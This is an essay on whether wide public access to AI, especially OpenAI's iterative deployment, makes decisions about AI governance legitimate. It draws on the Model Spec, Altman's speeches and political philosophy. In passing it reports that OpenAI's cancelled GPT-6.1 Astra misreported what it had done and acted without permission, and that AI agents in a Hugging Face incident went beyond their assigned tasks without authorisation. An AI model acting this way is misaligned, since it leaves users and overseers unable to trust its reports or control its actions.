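# Does broad public access to AI make decisions about its governance legitimate?

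## The claim, and the ideas needed to judge it

Companies that build artificial intelligence disagree about how widely to release it. Some, OpenAI above all, defend wide release on political as well as commercial grounds. They argue that people learn what a powerful technology does by using it, and that a society that has learned this can help shape the technology and set the rules for it. Critics answer that using a system is different from governing it. A billion people can have a chatbot on their phones while employees of one company decide how it behaves, and the critics ask what entitles those employees to decide. The dispute is about legitimacy, which in political philosophy means the moral right to make decisions that bind other people.

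OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a description of how its AI models should behave. The new version it issued on 29 October 2026 gives a concrete example to judge the question by. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company revised the document because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the company had regrouped the rules under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It had also dropped most of the rules on style, and it conceded that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

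Most rules in the Spec are defaults, which users and outside software developers can change. A smaller number are fixed limits that neither can change. In October, one fixed limit became a default. It says a model should control the side effects of its actions, for example by avoiding irreversible steps and acting in proportion to the task. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and noted that users can now override this rule. The practical difference may be small, since an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted judged that users could already do much the same. Still, side effects can reach affected non-users, people who bear the effects of AI systems without using them, such as someone whose file is deleted by another person's AI agent. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

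Who had the right to make this change? According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose an amendment, and a broad group from across its departments approves the final text. OpenAI also considers public feedback, which it credits with many past changes. When it released the October version, it asked people where they disagreed. The process OpenAI describes does not include a vote by users or require an outside body's approval.

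OpenAI expects AI to become a foundation of society, much like basic internet infrastructure, and it likens the Model Spec to a written constitution together with the case law that interprets it. People ask who had the right to adopt a constitution, so owning the product may not be enough to justify OpenAI's decisions about it. Ownership is enough for a restaurant, which can change its menu without a referendum, and diners who dislike the new one can eat elsewhere.

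### Kinds of access and kinds of decision

Access means being able to use an AI system through an app, a programming interface (which lets other software send requests to the model) or a downloaded copy. Who controls the system depends on which of these routes is used.

Most people have hosted access, which means the company runs the model on its own computers and users reach it over the internet. The company can therefore change the model for all users at once or withdraw it, and users who preferred the old version cannot keep it. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion this way, subject to terms of use. The developer cannot make copies that people already have follow any new rules it writes.

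Under restricted access, a developer releases a model only to selected people or organisations. Meta tried this in early 2023 with the weights of its language model LLaMA, which it offered to academic researchers and others case by case. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) reports that the weights leaked a week later, after which anyone could download them. It also reports that Google Research withheld the code for a technique for copying artistic styles, and that one person reproduced the technique in 11 days. A developer's stated release policy is therefore an unreliable guide to who can use the technology.

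A governance decision settles how a model behaves, whether and to whom a developer releases it, or what rules bind the developer. The new Model Spec is a decision about behaviour. OpenAI's reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, was a decision about release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Rules that bind developers come from legislatures and regulators. Seger and colleagues mention licences for those who may use high-risk systems and a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

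OpenAI chose to write the Model Spec and cancel Astra, whereas a statute would bind it whether or not it agreed. So an argument about access that works for one of these decisions may fail for another. A company could learn a lot from users' complaints about whether its chatbot is too preachy, but a legislature would learn much less from them about whether to require licences for models that could help someone design a toxin.

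### Legitimacy, authority and belief

Power is the ability to get one's way. Authority is the standing to decide for others. A referee has the authority to stop a match, while a spectator who stops it by running onto the pitch has only power. Legitimacy is the moral right to make decisions that bind others. The law can give a body authority without legitimacy. Colonial governors had full authority under imperial law, but few people now believe they were morally entitled to rule.

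After OpenAI said that it would allow erotic content for adult users of ChatGPT, its critics included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered them by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The remark suggests that OpenAI would need a mandate it lacks to forbid such content, but permitting it was also a decision that nobody had elected OpenAI to make.

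OpenAI shelved the feature in March 2026 after staff, investors and advisers pushed back, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times. The feature still had no launch date in September, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted. These groups evidently had the power to change the company's plans, but that does not mean they had better standing than anyone else to decide what adults may discuss with a chatbot.

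Writers on AI do not always use "legitimacy" to mean a moral right to decide. Seger and colleagues define it as "a state of acceptance that the decision-making process was fair and well-considered". This is closer to what political philosophers call perceived legitimacy, people's belief that someone has the right to decide. The belief can exist without the right, and the right without the belief. A government may win acceptance by censoring its critics, and the losers of a fair election may refuse to accept the result. So a survey that found ChatGPT's users content with OpenAI's rules would measure perceived legitimacy at most, and might measure only how much they like the product.

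Philosophers usually base the moral right to make binding decisions on consent, fair procedure or good results. On consent theories, a decision binds people because they agreed to let the decision-maker decide. On procedural theories, it binds them because it came out of a fair process, for example one that gave everyone subject to the decision an equal say. On theories based on results, the right to decide belongs to whoever will make decisions that serve people better than the available alternatives would.

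These theories raise different questions about the October change to the Model Spec. Someone who bases legitimacy on consent would examine what users agreed to when they signed up, and would then have to explain how the rules could bind, or fairly burden, people who never signed up. A proceduralist would ask who took part in approving the text and on what terms. Someone who judges by results would ask whether the new rules serve people better than the old ones did, or than another author's rules would. Many philosophers combine the theories, for example by requiring a fair procedure that also produces tolerably good results.

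### What people mean by "democratising AI"

Much of the debate uses the word "democratise", which can mean wider use of AI or shared control over it, and the two meanings are easily confused. Seger and colleagues found that AI companies use the word in four ways.

Democratising *use* means making AI systems easier for a wide range of people to use, as Microsoft proposed with its talk of putting intelligence into every application. Democratising *development* means helping more people to design and build them. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers built the language model BLOOM over a year, with coordination from the company Hugging Face and money from the French government. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money that AI earns. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would commit a company to giving away a meaningful share of its profits in any year when they passed a threshold such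 as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared.

The first three concern the distribution of the tool, the chance to build it, and the money. Governance concerns who makes decisions, including decisions about distribution, so it can conflict with the other three. If a population would rather keep a certain kind of system from being widely available, giving that population control will reduce access. Seger and colleagues, who think governance should take precedence, give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, but someone could use it to find chemical weapons. A community might reasonably make a democratic decision to limit the tool to a few laboratories and share the medicines widely.

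*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examines how papers on machine learning and natural language processing, the fields behind today's chatbots, use the word, which helps show how often it refers to governance in practice. The researchers collected papers published before 24 November 2023 from the main archive of computational linguistics and three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They extracted every sentence containing the letters "democra", excluding "democrats". They then removed irrelevant hits, such as names of organisations and sample sentences from datasets, first with an automatic filter and then by hand. This left 916 excerpts from 506 papers. Two of the researchers labelled the excerpts by theme and by the values and concepts that each one tied to democracy. They worked separately on the first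 300, reconciled their differences, and then labelled the rest independently.

Democratisation was the most common theme, with 213 papers. Another 67 discussed things that democracy needs or benefits from, 58 discussed dangers to it, and 35 used democracy as a mathematical idea, as when a program combines several predictions by majority vote. Papers about democratising something mostly associated the word with access, ease of use and lower cost, while the other papers associated democracy with decision-making, deliberation and debate. Of the 213 papers on democratisation, 59% gave no means of achieving it and 75% gave no goal for it. The team then read 30 of these papers in full and found no discussion of exactly what was being democratised and no plan for doing it.

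Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on themes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.97 for explicit ones. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. For concepts, the labels that connect democratisation with access, kappa was only 0.35, which Subramonian and colleagues consider respectable because the annotators had 110 concepts to choose from. A single researcher coded the causes and goals. The sample also covers only how scientists wrote up to late 2023, which is weak evidence about how company executives or legislators talk now. Even so, the close reading agrees with the counts, and Subramonian and colleagues join Seger and colleagues in advising people who mean access to say "access".

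### The weak claim and the strong claim

The case for wide release divides into two claims. The weak claim is that broad access helps society make governance decisions well. The strong claim is that broad access, or what users do with it, itself makes those decisions legitimate. OpenAI's official position does not amount to the strong claim. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls for democratic processes for key decisions "in addition to giving everyone access to AI".

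The weak claim is about cause and effect. Supporting it requires showing that wide use taught developers, voters or officials something they would otherwise have missed, and that their decisions improved as a result. The weak claim also includes the idea that a sensible public decision about AI requires experience of it, because that idea leaves open who decides. The strong claim is about who is entitled to decide. Supporting it requires showing why access, or something users do, confers that right, and whom the resulting decisions may bind.

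Speed limits are a comparable case. Drivers discover which junctions are dangerous, so a highway agency that listens to them will probably set better limits than one that works only from maps. This is a good reason to listen to drivers, but it does not explain why the agency may fine them. That authority comes from a statute passed by an elected legislature, not from the fact that they drive. Even strong evidence that drivers' reports had reduced accidents would not change the source of that authority.

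The strong claim could also be true if the weak one were false. Suppose using ChatGPT did amount to consent to OpenAI's rules. Those rules would then bind users even if the company had learned nothing from those users and had written the rules badly.

Theories that base legitimacy on results bring the two claims closer together. If making good decisions gives someone the right to decide, then evidence that access improves a developer's decisions somewhat supports the developer's claim to that right. But the developer would also have to decide better than the other candidates, including an elected government that could learn from the same wide use. The right would then rest on the quality of the decisions, which access had helped to improve.

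## The developers' case: release widely so that society can learn and decide

OpenAI's case for wide release grew out of its decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019 that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. As OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It gave researchers a much smaller version instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could build an equivalent model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

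### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal to publish the full GPT-2 model with a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, leaving time after each release for people to examine the model, discuss its implications for society and see the release's effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a study of how developers publish their models, counts four sizes released over nine months, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

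OpenAI used the intervals for research, and shared the full model with four institutions before publishing it. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists could misuse the model, the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect its output statistically. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell result: 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version it released that month, could still change its plan to publish the full model.

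When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, including its weights, in November 2019, it reported that readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version. Researchers at Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to MIT Technology Review, the company considered both the staged release and its research partnerships worth repeating.

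With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI began to learn from customers. From June 2020 it gave developers and researchers access through a programming interface, at first as a private trial and later without a waiting list. In November 2022 it released a free chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as the latest step in "iterative deployment", its name for releasing successively stronger models so that the company and society learn from each one. It asked users to report problems it did not yet know about, and offered them a chance to win up to $500 in credits. GPT-2's staged release had given specialists time to study the full model before anyone else got it, whereas OpenAI studied ChatGPT by watching how the public used it.

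Accounts differ on how far this broke with the past. In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the handling of GPT-2 to a view the company had since abandoned. It said OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap, and so had treated a modest system with outsized caution. The company now expected steady progress, in which it could learn from each system about the next. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and formerly led policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). Documents from 2019 partly support his complaint, since OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in steps, and studying each step, within three months of announcing it. In his 2026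 principles, Altman takes a middle position. He calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but says it led the company to iterative deployment.

### The argument in five steps

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) is OpenAI's fullest statement of why it releases models widely. Altman and the company have since repeated most of the argument, usually a piece at a time.

1. Nobody, the developer included, can reliably foresee what a new AI system will do once people have it.
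2. People judge a technology better once they have used it.
3. Mistakes with today's systems cost less than the same mistakes would with stronger ones.
4. Gradual release gives institutions time to respond before the next system arrives.
5. Wide and gradual release therefore lets society decide how to proceed, with better information and before the stakes are high.

OpenAI's best evidence that the effects of release are hard to foresee comes from its own mistakes. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what happened after it opened GPT-3 to developers. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. Because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing articles by hand, OpenAI capped the length of the text its models would produce. It then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including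 advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. A trial showed that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger. It had listed spam among its worries in 2019, so part of the surprise was how common some kinds of misuse were.

Researchers would have struggled to find this out in a laboratory. People who want to sell fake medicine do not volunteer for studies, and a team of testers cannot try everything that a large public will. OpenAI learned it because GPT-3 ran on the company's own computers, where staff could see misuse and respond to it. If the company had published the weights, it could not have seen most of that misuse. Harmless uses are also hard to predict. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives the example of jobs, where forecasting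 is difficult partly because AI systems' strengths and weaknesses differ from people's.

Developers argue that using AI teaches people things that reading about it does not. A nurse who catches a chatbot inventing a drug dose learns how convincing the invention looked, and will have a firmer opinion on whether hospitals should use chatbots than someone who has only read that they invent facts. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) reported that first-hand experience had brought people more effectively into the discussion about adopting AI.

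A 2023 essay in The New Atlantis by a critic of Altman imagined that Thomas Newcomen, who installed his first successful steam engine in 1712, had called a summit to decide how the world should use it. Queen Anne, Louis XIV and Peter the Great would have attended, along with a sample of serfs and peasants. None of them could have foreseen much of the Industrial Revolution from one engine pumping water out of a mine. The essay concluded that people cannot deliberate well about a problem they have not yet seen, and that democracies are therefore bad at regulating new technologies. OpenAI accepts much the same diagnosis, and its proposed remedy is to let people see the technology early and often.

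Early release is only attractive if early mistakes do little harm. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to avoid having "one shot to get it right" with a very powerful system. If a chatbot misreads an instruction, the user gets a useless paragraph. Developers would rather discover that fault in a chatbot than in an AI agent, a system that acts on a person's behalf, where it could do much more damage. Altman told an interviewer in April 2025 that people will not use agents unless they trust them not to empty their bank accounts or delete their data.

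This reasoning depends on the steady progress that OpenAI said in 2025 it expected. If abilities arrived in a leap, minor early mistakes might teach little about serious later ones. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its release plans if the harms of deployment, such as empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 it listed some alternatives to its usual releases, including releasing a model only to trusted users, or keeping the AI in-house and releasing a technology that the AI had developed.

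The argument about time draws on how societies adapted to earlier technologies. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, use the car as their example (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Cars became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests, all of which took time to devise. Altman has also given a smaller example from online shopping. His parents had convinced him that someone would steal his card number if he typed it into a website, so he would fill in the form and then phone the seller to read out the number. Companies built systems to catch fraud, and people relaxed. In both cases, institutions were reacting to a technology already in use, and it spread slowly enough for them to catch up.

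The interval between one AI system and the next has to be long enough for someone to notice a problem, work out a response and put it into effect. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Legislation can take longer. In November 2025 OpenAI said it expected the usual policy tools to work if AI spreads as earlier technologies did, but it did not expect much of ordinary regulation if superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives at a speed societies have never faced. Three months later Altman said early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

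He said so at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, in a speech that also contains the clearest short version of the argument. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he called iterative deployment a key strategic insight. He said society needs to use each new level of AI capability, have time to integrate and understand it, "and decide how to move forward". He thought this had worked surprisingly well so far. This is the weak claim, that using AI prepares society for a decision it makes separately, afterwards. Altman did not say in this passage who would make that decision or how it would bind OpenAI. The 2023 statement also makes the weak claim, that gradual release lets people work out collectively what they want while the stakes are relatively low.

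### Facts and values in the argument

Four of the five steps are mainly factual claims. Researchers could compare the harms developers predicted with those that occurred, or test whether people who use AI regularly understand it better than people who do not. They could examine whether faults in one generation of models helped predict problems in the next. They could also measure how long legislatures and agencies take to respond to a new system, and check whether developers wait for them.

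Some of these factual claims include value judgements. To say that early mistakes do less harm, someone has to decide which losses count and how to weigh a small harm to many people against a grave harm to a few. The people harmed may not be those who learn from the mistakes or enjoy the benefits. OpenAI touched on this problem in 2022, when it observed that a product can be good for its user and bad for society. Its example was fully automated copywriting, which helps people who produce content but could damage the supply of information that everyone else relies on. A copywriter might have an excellent experience with such a tool and learn very little from it about the damage.

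The conclusion also needs a moral premise that the factual steps don't supply, which is that society *ought* to decide. Even if wide release taught the public a great deal, a developer could acknowledge this and still make every decision itself. OpenAI holds the moral premise. In April 2023 it wrote that everyone AI affects should have "a significant say" in its future development. That standard is generous because it includes affected non-users as well as customers. The premise is a claim about fairness, so evidence about the benefits of using AI can't establish it.

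Wide release exposes people to faults the developer has not yet found, including some who never agreed to take part. The case for iterative deployment therefore depends on a second moral premise, that this risk is acceptable either because the harms are small or because the alternatives are worse. Altman took the latter view in New Delhi, where he said that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong in order to avoid a single catastrophic concentration of power.

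### What users want, and "small elite summits"

Altman made a bolder case in April 2025, when Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed him on stage at its annual conference (The Singju Post published the transcript). Anderson had asked one of OpenAI's own models for the most penetrating question he could put to Altman. The model produced a question about who had granted Altman or anyone else the moral authority to build a technology that could reshape the destiny of the human species.

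Altman first asked how Anderson would answer. Anderson did not know, and rephrased the question, asking what Altman's core values were and how they could assure the world that someone with so much power was entitled to it. Altman cited OpenAI's mission and its record. He said the company had put very capable AI, with a high degree of safety, into the hands of a great many people, and he thought it would be "hard to give us a bad grade on that". He admitted to mistakes and described OpenAI as "one voice" in the AI revolution. Altman was defending OpenAI by its results, with access as one of the good things it had done. He did not say that the people who received access had given the company authority.

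Later in the conversation, Anderson proposed a summit where a small group of ethicists and technologists would meet the heads of the AI companies and try to agree on safety limits for the whole world. Asked whether he would attend, Altman replied that he was "much more interested in what our hundreds of millions of users want". He said small elite summits had settled a lot in the past, but AI offered another way. A chatbot can talk to everybody on earth and learn what people collectively prefer, he argued, so there is less need for a few people "blessed by society" to sit in a room and decide.

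His example was a recent change to OpenAI's image generator. The company had tightly limited pictures that might offend people, such as violent scenes or images that reinforce a stereotype. He said that the elites in the room had been wrong about the limits people wanted, and that OpenAI could not point to any real-world harm the limits prevented. So it loosened them, and he was proud of that.

Anderson objected that hundreds of millions of people acting together have often produced results none of them intended, because they could not see where the next step would lead. Altman answered that the same is true of a hundred people in a room, and he hoped AI would make the larger group wiser. If someone told a chatbot what they wanted, it might ask whether they had considered another person's point of view or the effects on everyone else, but the user would still choose. Altman thought this could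 produce better collective decisions about governance than people had made before.

Of all Altman's statements, this comes closest to the strong claim. Later, in New Delhi, he described use as preparation for a decision. At TED he suggested that users' preferences, collected by AI, could replace a decision by people society had chosen to make it. He may have meant only that a company should find out what its customers want before it sets the rules, which the weak claim covers. But Anderson had asked about safety limits for the world, and Altman presented users' preferences as a better alternative to a meeting that would set those limits. On this second reading, users' preferences have some authority of their own.

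Altman did not explain how AI would combine the answers of people who disagree, which is the hard part of any voting system, or who would check the result. He also moved from "our users" to "everybody on earth" within a few sentences. By his own figures, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and roughly a tenth of the world used OpenAI's systems. To include the other nine-tenths, OpenAI's models would have to seek out the views of people who had never used them.

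OpenAI's written statements give users a smaller role. In 2023 the company said that society should agree on "extremely wide bounds" for the use of AI, and that individuals should have a lot of discretion within them. It hoped that the world's institutions would eventually set the bounds, and in the meantime planned experiments to gather outside opinion. It repeated the idea in November 2025, writing that adults should be able to use AI on their own terms within limits that society defines. This division is sensible because a user who wants a blunter chatbot needs nobody else's permission, and a product can settle the matter for that user by offering the choice. But the outer limits, which OpenAI assigns to society, also protect other people.

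### Where OpenAI says that access is not enough

Over the years, Altman has suggested several groups that could speak for society. According to The New Atlantis, he told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was looking for a way to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board for AI. In a 2023 television interview, he imagined representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions writing a document on what AI systems should and should not do, which developers would follow. At TED two years later, he preferred to have his users speak for society rather than a fairly elite meeting of that kind. He also dropped his proposal to the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI, though he still wanted outsiders to test very advanced models for safety.

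In 2026, Altman returned to the role of public institutions. In the New Delhi speech, he called democratisation the only fair and safe path, but he did not equate it with handing out software. "It is not enough to just give people tools and wealth," he said, according to Dailymotion's captions of the speech; they also need agency and power. He said the world urgently needed regulation and might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to coordinate it. In the principles he published that April, he called for democratic decision-making as well as access, so that AI laboratories would not make the key decisions alone. He also acknowledged that OpenAI might at times have to give users less power in order to make society more resilient, which would limit access.

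*Built for broad benefit*, from June, makes the most enthusiastic case for access of these documents. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s, and they want every person on earth to have a personal AGI. They argue mainly that widely shared power makes societies more resilient and free, which is a different argument from the one about learning. But they also say that public oversight matters as well as access, and that people, institutions and societies should shape the future along with the companies. They want an international organisation that could, among other things, slow the development of the most advanced AI when safety work needs time to catch up. To do that, the organisation would need the power to hold back a product even when people were eager to use it.

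In the same month, OpenAI (2026) published a more specific list of laws it supports. It backs state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most advanced models to report on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and that protect whistleblowers. It asks Congress to make a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate the most capable models. Once a comprehensive federal system exists, OpenAI wants it to override state laws on the same risks. A company can favour such laws for many reasons, including a wish for one set of rules instead of fifty, but a legal duty to report safety incidents would apply to OpenAI even if all its users were satisfied.

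## The case that spreading AI disperses power

On the argument from learning, access prepares people for decisions that society will make later. Another defence is that access leaves society with fewer such decisions to make, because people with capable AI of their own can decide more for themselves. Altman's remarks in the summer of 2026 lean this way. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Altman also worries that AI could escape human control, but he thinks people preoccupied with that danger may bring about concentrated control by giving up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a veiled reference to Dario Amodei, who runs the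 rival company Anthropic and wants more government regulation.

Altman has made the point about liberty more sweepingly, saying that humanity has suffered lasting harm every time it gave up freedom for security, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*. Taken literally, that is wrong, since drink-driving laws take away a freedom for the sake of safety and few people want it back. The narrower worry that powers granted out of fear tend to outlast the fear is easier to defend.

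The defence combines two ideas. The first is that when a decision binds only the person who makes it, nobody needs authority over anyone else, so the question of legitimacy hardly arises. A town does not vote on what its residents read, for example, because each of them can choose their own library books. The second is that when AI is widely held, a company or government will find it harder to dominate people, because they have strong tools too.

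### Buying and voting

An old idea in economics holds that customers "vote" with their money, because producers make more of what sells. On this view, people who want a blunter chatbot will switch to one and its rivals will notice, so no committee has to decide how blunt chatbots should be.

In *Individual Choice in Voting and the Market* (1954), James Buchanan, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on political decisions, compared an idealised market with an idealised democracy and found six differences. He thought the slogan "one dollar, one vote" was at best partly apt, because it draws attention to differences in wealth and obscures the other differences between markets and voting.

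| | Buying | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Buyers know what they will get | Voters cannot know which option will win |
| Taking part | Buyers choose for themselves and take the market as given | Voters know they are helping to choose for everyone |
| Responsibility | It rests on the buyer alone, who pays the cost | Voters share it, and any of them can abstain |
| Options | More of one thing means a little less of another | One option usually rules out the others |
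| Coercion | Buyers do not have to accept what they rejected | Losers have to live with what they voted against |
| Power | It varies with income | It is equal, at least ideally |

Buying is better than voting at giving each person what they chose. Bruno Leoni (1991), an Italian legal philosopher, argued in a lecture that Liberty Fund reprints as *Leoni on Voting and the Market* that even the weakest buyer can usually find something to choose and get, while a voter in the minority gets nothing or pays for something unwanted. He compared majority rule to 51 people with a dollar each pooling their money to buy the only gadget on sale, while 49 others with a dollar each go without.

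Some decisions about AI, such as how chatty a chatbot should be, suit this approach well. But a developer must either publish a model's weights or withhold them, and, as with an election, everyone lives with the result, whatever they preferred.

Buyers can also choose only from what is on sale. Buchanan acknowledged that a product with too few customers may disappear. He assumed perfect competition, with many sellers and none able to set the price, and said his conclusions would need to change where competition was imperfect. The market for the most capable AI models is far from perfectly competitive, because very few companies can afford to train one.

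Buying gives people less equal influence than voting does. A bank that licenses a model for 50,000 employees matters more to the developer than a student with a free account. Buchanan called this unequal power rather than unequal freedom, since nobody forces the poorer buyer to do anything. He accepted that the inequality could make a market unacceptable. He thought a society could correct it by redistributing income and then letting people buy what they liked, but that it had to decide on the redistribution by voting.

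Only buyers have a say in a purchase. Buchanan conceded in a footnote that when a purchase affects other people, buyers don't take all of its costs to society into account. This applies to people who are affected by AI but don't use it. For example, a voice actor who loses work because studios have bought voice-cloning software made none of those purchases and has no subscription to cancel.

Even among buyers, purchases are a poor guide to the rules people would choose for everyone. Buchanan's example was a businessman who puts up a billboard because the law allows it, yet would vote to ban billboards, including his own. Someone might also vote for the prohibition of alcohol and still visit a bootlegger without feeling inconsistent. People tend to apply their tastes when they buy and their values when they vote. Similarly, a student might use a chatbot to write essays because everyone else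 in the class does, and still support a ban. This complicates Altman's suggestion at TED that what hundreds of millions of users want could replace a summit on safety limits, because what they do with ChatGPT shows what they want for themselves, given what everyone else is doing.

Buchanan thought that people who care most about individual freedom and consistent choices have reason to prefer the market, and that people who care most about the general interest, or about equal power, may prefer the ballot. But he held that voters should decide which matters to leave to the market. So anyone who wants consumers to settle how AI develops still has to persuade voters to allow it.

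### AI as a counterweight

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, makes the fullest case for dispersing power in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He published it that August as a personal view, not as OpenAI policy. Ball starts by observing that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers and police had to follow orders, officials had to run the bureaucracy, and workers had to earn the wages that the state taxed. This gave ordinary people bargaining power, regardless of the constitution.

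If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, and a state can live off the output of data centres, rulers may no longer need to bargain with the population. Ball thinks people could lose their power in this way while elections carried on as usual. He borrows a phrase from James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution and doubted that "parchment barriers" would hold back people determined to gain power.

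Ball does not conclude that society should spread AI as widely as possible. The American founders, he writes, wanted centres of power that held one another in check, and they described this arrangement in terms borrowed from the physics of their day. It resembles a solar system, with its moons, planets and sun, rather than an even scattering of rocks. He says the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, or if individuals lack broad access to, or control over, the tools they use to express their freedom.

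Ball concedes that pretending "decentralization solves all problems" means ignoring risks that should by now be obvious, even for someone who believes it solves many of them. He cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not authorised. Giving more people agents does nothing by itself to prevent such incidents. Ball therefore accepts that a small category of serious risks calls for collective action, which he wants to keep as narrow and modest as possible. He also wants high-stakes actions by AI systems that affect bystanders to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, with strong privacy protection.

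Ball identifies a real danger, but it is less clear that access would remedy it. People had the bargaining power he describes because they could refuse to cooperate, for example by mutinying or withholding taxes. Someone with an AI subscription has nothing comparable to withhold, and a government that could manage without workers or soldiers would not need the cooperation of chatbot users either. Access might still help people to organise, check official claims or earn an independent living. How much it helped would depend on how their AI compared with the government's.

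Someone also has to set up a balance of power. The American founders wrote a constitution that divided power among institutions, and elected state conventions ratified it. Ball's proposal to trace what AI systems do would likewise need a body that could write the rule and enforce it against people who would rather not be traced. If Ball is right, society may need fewer central decisions than some advocates of regulation suppose, but those decisions would still need to be binding.

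### Renting a model and keeping a copy

Access to AI does little to offset a company's power if the company can take that access away. With hosted access, the provider can change the model, raise the price or close an account. Similarly, an electricity monopoly that connects every home can still cut any of them off.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* made a similar point about the principles Altman published in April 2026. Altman presented a choice between a future in which a few companies hold the power of superintelligence and one in which people in general hold it. The Decoder noted that he left out a third possibility, a range of competing providers. Altman focused on access for end users, which means OpenAI can remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation.

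Open weights meet this objection much better. People who have downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer changes its policy, goes bankrupt or no longer wants them as users. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a 2026 survey of research on responsible AI, reports that Kapoor and others, in an earlier paper, considered open-weight models probably essential for reducing people's exposure to "a reversal in corporate strategy". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the spread of power among the main benefits of open weights, because they let people outside a few powerful countries and laboratories develop, evaluate and govern AI.

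Much of the American technology industry publicly backed open-weight models in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had released a powerful one, Kimi K3, and some US officials wanted to restrict access to Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed at first, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic never did. Microsoft put the total at more than 270 companies and organisations when it stopped accepting signatures.

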